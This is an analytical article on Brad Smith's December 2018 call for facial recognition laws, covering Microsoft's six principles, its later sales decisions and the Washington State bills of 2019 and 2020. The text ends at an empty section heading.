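# Microsoft's December 2018 facial recognition principles and the state bills that followed

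## What the December 2018 post asked governments to do

On 6 December 2018 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, asked governments to start passing laws on facial recognition in 2019. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces, either to confirm who someone claims to be or to find out who they are. Smith made the request in *Facial recognition: It's time for action*, a post on Microsoft's policy blog. The post proposes laws on bias, privacy and police surveillance, and sets out six principles for Microsoft's own work. Legislators in several American states took up bills on the same matters, and Washington, Microsoft's home state, enacted a law in 2020.

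### How the software works

Facial recognition software finds the face in an image and converts it into a facial template, a string of numbers that encodes its distinctive features. The software then compares two templates to produce a similarity score, and if the score reaches a threshold, it treats the two faces as the same person's. The system's owner picks the threshold, and Grother (2026) points out in *Face Recognition* that this is a policy choice. Patrick Grother tests these algorithms for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

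Verification compares the face in front of a phone or passport gate with the one template on file for the person it is supposed to be. Identification is used when the operator has a face but no name. The software searches for a match by comparing the face's template with a gallery, the templates of everyone in the system. Adding someone to the gallery is called enrollment.

Facial recognition software makes a false match when it identifies two different people as the same person, and a miss when it fails to connect two images of one person. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases misses. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) noted that someone whose phone fails to recognize them can try again, but a false match in a fraud or surveillance search could lead to a false accusation or detention.

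Criminal investigators often search without a threshold. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes investigative searches in which the software can return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, and a person compares them with the photograph. The software returns a full list even when the right person is not in the gallery, so avoiding a false match then depends on the reviewer.

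### From a call for study to a call for laws

Smith's proposals grew out of a controversy in June 2018. While the country was arguing about the separation of immigrant children from their families at the southern border, a tweet drew attention to a Microsoft marketing post from January. The post described a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. Some people demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract. In July, Smith replied in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) that the contract covered email, calendars and document management, not facial recognition. But he accepted that the technology raised broader questions, and he wanted Congress to appoint a bipartisan expert commission to study them. He offered eight questions as a start, including whether the law should set minimum accuracy levels and whether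 people whom a system misidentifies should have legal rights.

The December post dropped the commission. It also dropped those two ideas, at least as proposals for a first law. Smith now thought there were enough answers for "good, initial legislation", and he presented them on the day of the post at an event in Washington, D.C. Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018) is the transcript of that event.

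Smith's central argument is about competition. If a company declines to sell facial recognition to a government because it expects misuse, and a less careful rival makes the sale, the careful company loses market share and the government gets its software anyway. Microsoft had made part of this point in July. In December Smith described a "commercial race to the bottom", in which companies have to choose between social responsibility and success in the market. They would not face that choice under a law that binds every vendor, which is why he spoke of building a floor. He told the Brookings Institution audience that Microsoft had already turned down deals because it worried about people's rights, and that it did not want the market to shift toward companies that gave the matter less thought.

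This is a persuasive case for having some floor, but it does not settle how high the floor should be, which is most of what critics later disputed. Smith also addressed the suspicion that companies ask for regulation when they are losing. He said Microsoft was ahead and cited its results in NIST's latest test. That answers the suspicion, but Microsoft's support for regulation may still be self-interested, since a vendor with top scores has the least to fear from compulsory testing.

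Smith wanted governments to pass limited laws soon and learn from them. He argued that in five years the technology would have spread and its problems would be much harder to contain. When an audience member asked whether legislation might be premature, he replied that his proposal was not very burdensome and predicted that others would want more. The moderator, Darrell West, asked about a minimum accuracy requirement and about recourse for people whom the software misidentifies. Smith preferred to give the market a couple of years before imposing absolute requirements, and he did not answer the question about recourse.

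### Bias: testing and human review

Two of the four measures on bias would rely on market forces. Vendors would have to document what their software can and cannot do, in terms that customers and consumers understand. They would also have to let third parties "conduct and publish reasonable tests" for accuracy and unfair bias. Vendors of online services would have to offer an application programming interface (API) or an equivalent way for testers to send in images and get results.

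Smith complained that some academic tests had left out market leaders, and that some vendors had responded to advocacy groups' tests by criticizing the method. He named no one, but the description fits Amazon. FCW's *Microsoft president calls for government oversight on facial recognition* (2018) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run a test that summer in which Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested. Amazon said that the ACLU was not using the technology correctly, according to the same article. Smith told the Brookings Institution that a testing law would not need to pass everywhere. If one important state required access for testing, vendors would have to provide it to do business there, and the results would be available to everyone. He was more hopeful about the states than about Congress for 2019, and said that Microsoft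 was already working with legislators on draft language.

Smith's post mentions findings that software makes more errors when determining the gender of women and people of color, but it doesn't name the research. He appears to mean *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type using a dermatological scale, and ran them through three commercial products that label a face as male or female.

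| Error rate in labeling gender, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product had an overall error rate of 6.3 percent, but it was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five. All three companies then released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which appeared after Smith's post, reported that when the test was repeated in August 2018, overall errors had dropped by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Microsoft's gap between the best and worst group had shrunk from 20.8 points to about 1.5. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 percent for darker-skinned women. This is decent evidence for Smith's theory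 that published tests push vendors to improve, though nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier, and a vendor can improve on one benchmark without improving everywhere.

These historical results concern guessing gender, which is a different task from recognizing a person. A gender classifier assigns one face to a category that its developers built in, while recognition software measures how similar two templates are. An error rate of 20.8 percent on the first task therefore cannot be used as an error rate for the second. Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that people widely cited gender studies as proof that facial recognition was inaccurate, when the studies had not tested it. Smith was careful about this distinction in the post but looser in the speech, where he went straight from "differential error rates" to a higher risk of misidentification.

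Smith did cite NIST's evaluation of 127 algorithms by name, writing that Microsoft's were consistently the most accurate or nearly so. This holds for investigative searches. In a gallery of 12 million people, Microsoft's best algorithm failed to put the right person first in only 0.45 percent of searches. But when the threshold was strict enough that only one in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery produced a false match, Grother and colleagues found that the same algorithm missed 15.8 percent, against 10.7 percent for the best competitor. Smith brought up the test right after describing Microsoft's work on recognizing faces of different ages and skin tones, but NIST had expressly left demographics for a later report, so the test could not have confirmed any progress there. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) pointed out that Microsoft had entered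 this test for the first time that year. The entries were also prototypes that developers chose to send in. Smith's API rule has an advantage over NIST's arrangement because it would let testers examine the product that customers buy.

The demographic report came out in December 2019 and covered 189 algorithms. Miss rates differed between groups, often by a factor of less than three, but Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often varied by factors of 10 to more than 100. With the better-quality photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. Women had more false matches than men. A few of the identification algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so these differences are not inherent in the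 technology.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then, but these differences remain. In June 2026 Grother showed results for one algorithm comparing men aged 20 to 35 with other men of the same age and country of birth. At the same threshold, the false match rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. Better cameras will not fix this. NIST's current *FRTE Demographics* page explains that false matches come mainly from faces that really are similar, and that they occur in pristine photographs too.

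Searching a gallery can magnify the difference. Suppose the software compares a man with each of 1,000 other men in a gallery, all from his country and age group. If the false match rate for one comparison is *f* and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^1000. That is about 4 percent at the Polish rate and about 48 percent at the Ghanaian rate. These figures are only illustrative, because operators of large galleries can set stricter thresholds and some search algorithms work differently.

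Smith did not think people should have to wait for the market to correct bias. His other two measures to address it apply to organizations that use the software. One would require them to conduct meaningful human review before making final decisions in "consequential use cases", such as those that risk bodily or emotional harm or affect someone's fundamental rights, freedom or privacy. The other would make clear in law that using facial recognition does not exempt anyone from existing anti-discrimination laws.

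Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, D.C., responded the day after the post and liked most of this, but questioned whether the list of consequential cases was broad enough, since it was unclear whether losing a job opportunity to a bad match would count. A more basic problem is that people are not very good at reviewing matches. Grother and colleagues had called human review "error prone" a few days before Smith made it central to his post. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* includes the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours for a carjacking after a false match. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026. How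 well a review requirement works depends on the training and evidence behind it, and the post has almost nothing on either beyond the word "qualified".

### Privacy: notice as consent

Smith proposed two rules for shops and other businesses. Anyone using facial recognition to identify consumers would have to post a conspicuous notice. The law would treat consumers as having consented if they then walked in or went on to use an online service with such a notice. People who saw the notice could ask questions or take their business elsewhere.

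This consent by notice is the weakest part of the package. It works for someone choosing between two cafés, but some customers have no alternative. The ACLU of Washington's *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018), published five days after the post, gives the example of a neighborhood with a single grocery store, where a customer who is poor or disabled, or who cannot easily travel, has no real way to refuse. Public Knowledge raised the same problem about the only airport or train station in an area, asking whether a person who will not consent loses the right to travel. A sign at the door is useful because it tells these people what is happening to them, but treating their entry as consent gives the business a legal defense based on a choice they never had.

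Public Knowledge also pointed out that a company doing no more than Smith proposed would break the law in Illinois and Texas. It wanted security requirements for facial data, which, unlike a password, cannot be changed after a leak. It also wanted limits on how long companies keep the data, on sharing it, and on using it for new purposes.

Smith anticipated this objection in the post, acknowledging that consumer groups would want more and that European law already went further. He mentioned limits on reuse and rights to see and correct one's data as things that "could" apply. But in the United States, he wrote, regulation might "take one quick step", after which everyone could learn from experience before deciding on others. He was a little more cautious in his speech at the Brookings Institution, where he said consent would be implied "at least in a limited way for particular uses", a limit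 that does not appear in the post. His argument for starting with one step would be stronger if that step were notice alone. Legislators could have required signs in 2019 and left consent open, but a statute that defines entry as consent settles the question that Smith said needed more experience.

### Police surveillance and the limits of the warrant rule

The third proposal would limit government surveillance. Smith warned that a government could combine cameras, cloud computing and facial recognition to follow anyone anywhere, and he invoked Orwell's *1984*. He would allow the police to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public places only with a court order, or in an emergency involving imminent danger or risk of death or serious physical injury. The order should usually require probable cause, as a search warrant does, with possible exceptions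 for purposes such as finding missing persons.

Smith built the legal argument on *Carpenter v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had decided in June 2018. The Court held that police need a warrant to obtain phone company records that show where a person's cellphone has been. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a person has a "legitimate expectation of privacy in the record of his physical movements", even though people move about in public and share their location with the phone company. A network of cameras that recognizes faces can produce the same record without the phone. Smith argued that people's faces deserve the same protection as their phones. He thought the Court might well agree one day, but saw no reason for legislatures to wait.

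The analogy to *Carpenter* is a good one, and Public Knowledge accepted it, but it also explains why the rule is so narrow. *Carpenter* is about a record of movements over time, and Smith said at the Brookings Institution that "ongoing" means "following someone around". A detective who runs one photograph of a stranger through a gallery of driver's license pictures is not following anyone, so the rule would not require a court order, an emergency, or even suspicion of a crime. Public Knowledge asked what would happen if the photograph came from a protest or a mosque, and noted that New York police had once used license plate readers to identify worshippers. It also wanted limits on what private companies could voluntarily give the government.

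The rule also doesn't cover scanning a crowd. Smith's example of an emergency was the police needing to follow a dangerous person who had entered a stadium. But to detect that person by facial recognition, the police would have to check everyone who comes through the gate, and his proposal restricts only what happens afterward. The ACLU of Washington considered this the most dangerous gap, because it would let governments set up general surveillance without suspecting anyone in particular. It also distrusted the emergency exception, arguing that law enforcement had often ignored the limits on similar powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

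These points reflected a deeper disagreement about what should come first. Smith assumed the technology would spread and asked how to govern it, while the ACLU of Washington wanted the public to decide first whether to have it at all. The ACLU called on Microsoft to stop selling it to governments and to support a federal moratorium, a temporary ban on government use. It argued that more accurate software would not solve the problem, because the police would still direct it at the communities they already watched most. Smith's own warning that the genie would be hard to put back in the bottle supports the ACLU's case at least as much as his. If a surveillance network is that hard to undo, it is risky to let it grow under a light first law and correct the law later.

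## The six principles and Microsoft's own conduct

Smith did not want to wait for legislators, so in the December post he also committed Microsoft to six principles for its own facial recognition work. Rich Sauer, a Microsoft deputy general counsel, repeated them in a second post on 17 December. His post linked to a longer explanatory document, *Six Principles for Developing and Deploying Facial Recognition Technology*. IAPP's *Microsoft introduces principles to guide facial recognition technology* summarized Sauer's post for privacy professionals.

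### What Microsoft committed itself to

The principles address the same problems as the laws that Smith proposed, but Microsoft chose its verbs carefully, and most of them are weaker.

| Principle | What Microsoft would do | What Smith wanted the law to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Strive to treat all people fairly | Make vendors open their products to independent testing |
| Transparency | Document and communicate capabilities and limitations | Make vendors do the same |
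| Accountability | Encourage and help customers to keep appropriate human control of consequential uses | Make customers conduct meaningful human review |
| Non-discrimination | Prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service | Confirm that discrimination law still applies |
| Notice and consent | Encourage private customers to give notice and secure consent | Make businesses post a notice, and treat entry as consent |
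| Lawful surveillance | Advocate safeguards, and refuse deployments that it believes endanger democratic freedoms | Make police get a court order for ongoing surveillance, except in emergencies |

Fairness is the weakest commitment of the six. Microsoft promised only to strive for it, so it would be very hard to show that the company had broken its promise. The principle sets no error rate that a product must meet before sale, and it doesn't promise access for outside testers, although Smith wanted the law to guarantee that access. Transparency is much easier to check, because it depends on whether the documentation exists.

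Smith asked legislators to require notice, while Microsoft itself would only encourage it. His argument about a race to the bottom explains part of this gap, since a vendor that insists on signs may lose customers to one that does not. But Microsoft was willing to ban unlawful discrimination in its terms of service, and it could have required notice there too. The principle is better than the proposed law in one respect, because Microsoft would encourage customers to "secure consent", while the law would have presumed it. The principle covers only private customers, so Microsoft did not promise to encourage government agencies to give notice.

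Only the last principle commits Microsoft to turning down business. It is broader than Smith's warrant rule because it could also cover scanning a whole crowd, but it depends on what Microsoft believes, with no outside check. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft prepares to operationalize principles for responsible use of facial recognition*, Smith said in January 2019 that Microsoft would, for example, decline public surveillance in a country where it could not be confident about human rights, and American police uses that could unduly risk discrimination. Microsoft did not rule out selling to the police, although the ACLU had asked it to, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft adopts ethical principles aiming to bar misuse of face recognition technology* noted.

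People often confuse these principles with Microsoft's six general principles for AI, which also date from 2018. The general ones are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The two lists share the names fairness, transparency and accountability, but only the facial recognition list includes notice and consent, non-discrimination and lawful surveillance. *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023) explains that the general principles later became the basis of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI products. (This Smith is Gare Smith, a lawyer at Foley Hoag, the firm that Microsoft hired for the assessment.) Microsoft made its 2022 changes mainly under the general principles.

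### The March 2019 deadline

Microsoft gave itself until the end of March 2019 to put the principles into operation. Its *Transparency Note* (2019), dated 29 March, covers Face API, the cloud service that lets developers add facial recognition to their own software. Microsoft described the note as part of its effort to implement the principles.

In the note, Microsoft told customers to choose the match threshold according to the system's purpose. A bank should prefer missed matches to false ones and offer locked-out customers another way in, while someone sorting family photographs can tolerate a few false matches. Microsoft advised customers to run a trial at the actual site, with people as diverse as those the system would scan, and to check whether errors fell more heavily on some groups. It recommended the service only for recognizing people over 18, and disclosed that Face API had no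 built-in defense against someone holding a photograph up to the camera.

The note has two large omissions. It gives no error rates for Face API because, Microsoft said, accuracy depends on each customer's system. That is true of the finished system, but Microsoft could still have published results for its own software on a specified set of test images, broken down by demographic group. The note also expressly excludes gender and age prediction, although gender prediction was the function Buolamwini and Gebru had tested.

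Microsoft gave only advice on human review and notice. It "strongly recommends" that the people who judge matches be trained and that private customers obtain consent before capturing anyone's image. The note is good evidence that Microsoft met the deadline on transparency, but it doesn't show that the ban on unlawful discrimination was in force, because that depended on the terms of service and the note is only informational.

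### The California police request

In April 2019 Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had recently refused to supply a California law enforcement agency with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras. "Anytime they pulled anyone over, they wanted to run a face scan," Smith said, according to Claims Journal (2019). Microsoft concluded that the system would lead officers to hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than other people. Smith said the company had also refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free. But it had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison.

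The patrol request is a hard case for the technology because police would scan many innocent people. Even at the strict rate from NIST's 2018 test, one false match per thousand searches, an agency that scanned 100,000 drivers who were not in its database would get about 100 false matches, each during a police stop. In a prison, by contrast, the staff already know who should be there and can control the camera and the lighting.

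Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* includes a case study that is probably about the same request, though it doesn't name the agency. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition for traffic stops, for checking people into prison, and for verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses for a sensitive uses review, which Microsoft applies when a product could deny someone an important service, cause serious harm or restrict human rights. A working group of Aether, the committee that advises the company's leaders on AI, rejected the use in traffic stops as "premature". It allowed a proof of concept in the prison, provided that staff received training and humans kept appropriate control. Smith's refusal and his prison deal may therefore have come from the same request.

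The principles of fairness and lawful surveillance both applied here, and the outcome fits them, though it is less clear whether they were the reason for it. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports Microsoft's later account that the review process helped convince the company that facial recognition needed laws. Smith was already calling for laws in 2018, so the review may have come before the principles and helped shape them. Either way, this case is the best evidence that Microsoft would turn down a sale on these grounds. The word "premature" also left open the possibility that better software would change Microsoft's answer, which the ACLU of Washington would not have accepted.

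### AnyVision

Microsoft had less control over a company it partly owned. In June 2019 AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition firm, announced a $74 million investment from a group that included M12, Microsoft's venture capital arm. In *Response from Microsoft* (2019), published that August, M12 said AnyVision had agreed to comply with the facial recognition principles as part of the deal. At least on paper, this made a voluntary policy a condition of investment.

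NBC News and other outlets then reported that AnyVision's technology was helping to surveil Palestinians throughout the West Bank. In October Microsoft brought in former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to audit AnyVision. According to PBS's *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition startup*, the Israeli military had installed face scanners at crossings where Palestinians enter Israel from the West Bank. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision* records that the auditors confirmed AnyVision's technology was used at border checkpoints. But they found that it had never powered a mass surveillance program in the West Bank, and they could not substantiate a breach of the pledge Microsoft required of its portfolio companies.

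Microsoft sold its stake anyway. The company explained in M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (27 March 2020) that a minority investor generally cannot oversee another company's sensitive technology as closely as its own. Microsoft also stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition.

The lawful surveillance principle prompted the audit but did not decide the outcome, since Microsoft withdrew its investment after its auditors found no breach. Its stated reason for withdrawing is sensible, but was just as true when M12 invested. The auditors also answered a rather narrow question, because a checkpoint scanner can fall short of mass surveillance and still leave a traveler with no practical way to refuse. The notice and consent principle does not help that traveler, because it covers only private customers.

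### The June 2020 pledge on police sales

On 11 June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that IBM had stopped selling the technology earlier that week and that, the day before Smith's announcement, Amazon had suspended police use for a year.

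Smith said that Microsoft had no police customers in the United States at the time, and that this was "a result of the principles", according to the transcript in Bekker's *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (2020). The California refusal partly supports him, but the principles did not forbid police sales. Emails that the ACLU obtained in a lawsuit show that Microsoft tried to sell its software to the Drug Enforcement Administration between September 2017 and December 2018, the month it adopted the principles. FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition* reports that the agency ran a pilot but had not bought the product by November 2018, because of criticism of the FBI's use of similar technology.

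The pledge went further than the principles, which had left Microsoft to judge each deployment separately. The principles had not changed since 2018, so they cannot explain why Microsoft acted that week. The protests and the announcements by IBM and Amazon explain it better, and Smith more or less said so when he called it a moment to listen and "do more". The pledge also had little immediate cost for Microsoft, which had no police customers.

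Microsoft's choice to leave the market was in tension with Smith's own theory of a race to the bottom. In the same interview, he warned that the country would not be better off if all the responsible companies "cede this market" to less careful ones, and he urged Congress to act.

The pledge covered only police departments. When an interviewer asked about federal law enforcement a week later, Smith said Microsoft had no such customers then, but he would not promise to refuse them. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the pledge a good step and asked Microsoft to make it permanent. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California wanted the company to stop promoting state bills that, in his view, would legitimize police use of the technology. But Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, called for Microsoft to lose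 its federal contracts in a tweet that President Trump shared.

### Limited Access and the end of emotion and gender labels

Until 2022, most of Microsoft's rules for customers were advice. On 21 June 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before they could use its software to verify or identify people. Applicants had to state their purpose, and Microsoft would approve only certain purposes and kinds of customer. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval or lose access. Anyone could still use the software to detect whether an image contained a face.

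On the same day, Microsoft stopped offering new customers the classifiers that guess emotional state, gender, age and features such as hair and makeup from a person's face. Existing customers again had a year. The company's reasons for dropping emotion recognition included the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions" and the fact that the link between expression and feeling does not hold across regions and groups. It also worried that customers could use any of these labels to stereotype people or deny them services. It kept the capabilities for a few accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, its app for people with impaired vision.

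In 2018, after *Gender Shades* reported errors in Microsoft's gender classifier, the company made the classifier more accurate. Four years later it withdrew the general-purpose version, because even an accurate gender label can help someone discriminate.

The fairness, accountability and non-discrimination principles all support these changes, but the decision came from the new version of the Responsible AI Standard, and so from Microsoft's general AI principles. Microsoft (2022) said the controls drew on its experience with Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates synthetic voices, where it had already restricted access and defined acceptable uses. Of the four decisions, this one probably did the most to give the facial recognition principles force, because Microsoft could now refuse a customer in advance, whereas in 2019 it had mostly offered advice.

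### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Access has remained narrow. Under the terms in use in mid-2025, Microsoft offered the Face service's recognition features only to organizations that work directly with its account teams, and only for approved uses. It decides on each application at its "sole discretion". According to the documentation online in June 2026, approved uses for businesses include verifying a customer's identity, controlling entry to a building and searching a media archive. Government agencies may also search for missing persons and respond to life-threatening emergencies. Microsoft describes these emergencies in the same words Smith used for the exception to his warrant rule.

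Microsoft also turned the California refusal into a general rule. Police anywhere in the world may not use the service with body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in real time in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft lists ongoing surveillance of an individual among the uses to "avoid", which sounds like advice, but it is not on the list of approved uses, so a customer who asked for it should not get access.

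Notice and consent have changed less. Customers are responsible for both "as appropriate and required" by data protection law, which adds little where the law requires neither. But Microsoft now advises customers to avoid settings where people cannot opt out of enrollment, which is closer to the critics' position in 2018 than Smith's consent by notice was.

Every customer who sets up a new Face resource must agree that the service will not be used by or for police departments in the United States. The ban names state and local police but not federal agencies, so the gap Brad Smith left in 2020 seems to remain. It also applies to Microsoft's own facial recognition features and does not mention other vendors' software running on Microsoft's cloud. This limit is significant because Gare Smith and colleagues found that, in most of its dealings with law enforcement, Microsoft supplies a platform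 on which others build.

The condition for lifting the ban has become vaguer. Smith spoke of a national law in 2020, while the current documentation refers only to "strong regulation, grounded in human rights". Read literally, a state law might be enough, although Washington had already enacted one when Smith made the pledge, and Microsoft evidently did not consider it sufficient. There still appears to be no national law of the kind he asked for, and Microsoft was still treating the condition as unmet in June 2026.

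## Washington State: the failed 2019 bill and the 2020 law

Smith had said that Microsoft was working with state legislators on draft language. By January 2019, Senator Reuven Carlyle, a Seattle Democrat, had introduced the Washington Privacy Act, a general data protection bill (SB 5376, with HB 1854 as its House companion). A Senate committee revised it in February. The revised version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5376* (2019), has one section on facial recognition by companies and another on surveillance by government agencies. It distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data for them. A shop that scans its customers' faces is a controller, and the supplier that runs the software for it is a processor.

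Washington's 2019 bill failed. In 2020 the state enacted a different one, SB 6280, which covers only government agencies. Its text is now in the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, part of the Revised Code of Washington.

| | The post, December 2018 | The 2019 bill, sections 14 and 15 | The 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Vendors explain capabilities and limitations "in terms that customers and consumers can understand" | The same, in the same words | Agencies describe capabilities and limitations in a public report |
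| Testing | Third parties may "conduct and publish" reasonable tests | Third parties may "conduct" reasonable tests | Agencies must make vendors allow independent tests, and vendors must act on material unfair differences within 90 days |
| Human review | Before final decisions in "consequential use cases" | Before final decisions based on profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects | For agency decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
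| Notice and consent | A clear notice; entering the premises or using the online service counts as consent | A clear notice; entering the premises counts as consent | No rule for businesses; agencies must hold public consultations |
| Surveillance | Court order or emergency for ongoing surveillance of specified people | The same | Warrant, emergency or missing-person order, also for real-time identification and persistent tracking |

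### A bill in the post's own words

The wording of the 2019 bill is so close to that of Microsoft's December 2018 post that whoever drafted the bill must have worked from the post or from the same notes. Both describe a "conspicuous notice" that "clearly conveys" the use of the software, and both define an emergency as "imminent danger or risk of death or serious physical injury".

The bill's most important departure from Smith's proposal was that it let outside testers "conduct" tests, but not "conduct and publish" them. Publication was the point of his proposal, because customers cannot compare products using unreleased results. The bill did not forbid publication, but a vendor whose terms of service did could have argued that testers had no right to publish. The vendor would also have chosen the testing interface. The 2020 law also omitted "publish."

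The bill defines consent as a "clear affirmative act" that is specific, informed and unambiguous. Companies that needed consent for other risky uses of personal data would have had to meet that definition, but for facial recognition, section 14 lets a sign at the door count as consent. The bill did leave out the part of Smith's proposal that applied the same rule to online services.

The bill's human review provision included employment in its list of significant decisions, which settled a question Public Knowledge had asked about the post. But it required review only for "profiling", which it defined as automated evaluation of things like a person's health, reliability or movements. Smith had written about people whom a false match keeps out of an event or stops from buying something, and turning someone away at the door probably would not have counted as profiling.

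Section 14 would also have made one of Microsoft's principles binding on its competitors by requiring every supplier's contracts to prohibit unlawful discrimination. Only the attorney general could have enforced the act, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. The bill expressly ruled out a private right of action, so individuals could not have sued under it. It would have overridden city and county rules on how companies handle personal data.

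### The rival moratorium

According to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*, which follows reporting by Wired, the ACLU drafted its own bill, a moratorium on government use that had support from both parties. The Senate version is the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5528* (2019). Two of its three sponsors, Bob Hasegawa and Rebecca Saldaña, had also sponsored Carlyle's bill. The third, Joe Nguyen, later sponsored the 2020 law.

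SB 5528 would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until three things happened. The attorney general had to certify that independent tests of the five most common systems showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. A task force of 15 people from communities that had historically been under surveillance had to report on the likely harms. Then the legislature had to pass a law accepting that the conditions had been met and setting limits on use. People could have sued over violations, and courts could not have admitted the resulting evidence.

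The accuracy condition was nearly impossible to meet, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough test images, and NIST later reported substantial differences. The moratorium would probably have lasted until a later legislature dropped the condition, which the ACLU may not have seen as a drawback.

A Microsoft attorney told a committee that the bill would block beneficial government uses, and a representative of the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs agreed. Carlyle defended his own bill by arguing that the attorney general could police its emergency exception and that a moratorium would stifle innovation. He told Wired that government should not decide which commercial applications people may use. That is a weak argument against this bill, which restricted only what government agencies could use. The House version, HB 1654, passed the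 Appropriations Committee at the end of February 2019 and, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1654* (2019), went to the Rules Committee the next day, but it never became law.

### How the privacy bill died

Carlyle's bill passed the Senate 46 to 1 in March. By its House hearing, it was in a second substitute version (Bock and Anderson, 2019, *Facial recognition and data privacy bill heard in House*). In April it nearly failed in the House Appropriations Committee. Members kept it alive by stripping it to little more than its title so that negotiations could continue in private (GeekWire, 2019). According to the ACLU, the only outside parties invited were Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and the Association of Washington Business.

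Government Technology's *Why Did Washington State's Privacy Legislation Collapse?* reports that the governor's office hosted the meetings and that legislators took part. Emails supplied by the ACLU show the invitations to industry. Representative Zack Hudgins, who chaired the House technology committee, was not sure that the industry's influence was "disproportionate", but he conceded that a room with companies and no consumer groups "certainly doesn't look good". The ACLU was right to complain about who was invited. Still, any outsized influence the companies may have had was not enough to pass the bill. The House and Senate could not agree on facial recognition, on several definitions, or on whether people should be able to sue.

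### Two bills in 2020

In 2020 supporters split the facial recognition rules between two bills. Carlyle's new privacy bill, SB 6281, included the rules for companies, and Nguyen's SB 6280 set the rules for government. Microsoft backed both.

SB 6281 dropped consent by notice. Businesses would still have had to post a sign, but they would also have needed a person's consent before enrolling their image, except for security or safety purposes under certain conditions. This was a real concession to critics of the 2018 post, although the exception covers one of the main reasons a shop would want the software. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (2020) that the bill passed the Senate easily but failed because the House added a private right of action. Carlyle thought enforcement by the attorney general would be more effective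 than individual lawsuits, and a conference committee could not resolve the disagreement before the session ended.

The House also tried to toughen SB 6280. Its version, described in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), included rules for companies, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation. It also let people sue agencies and required an elected council or similar body to approve each use of the technology in advance. The Senate refused these amendments, and the final law has none of them. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the compromise passed 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate, much narrower margins than the earlier 46 to 1 vote.

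Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored a three-year moratorium, called the result "a sensible compromise" in the Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. Hudgins said the bill was not perfect and looked forward to improving it with the help of a new task force. Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on 31 March 2020 but vetoed the task force. The ACLU of Washington complained that this removed "any semblance of community oversight", since the task force would have had seats for community representatives.

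### The senator from Microsoft

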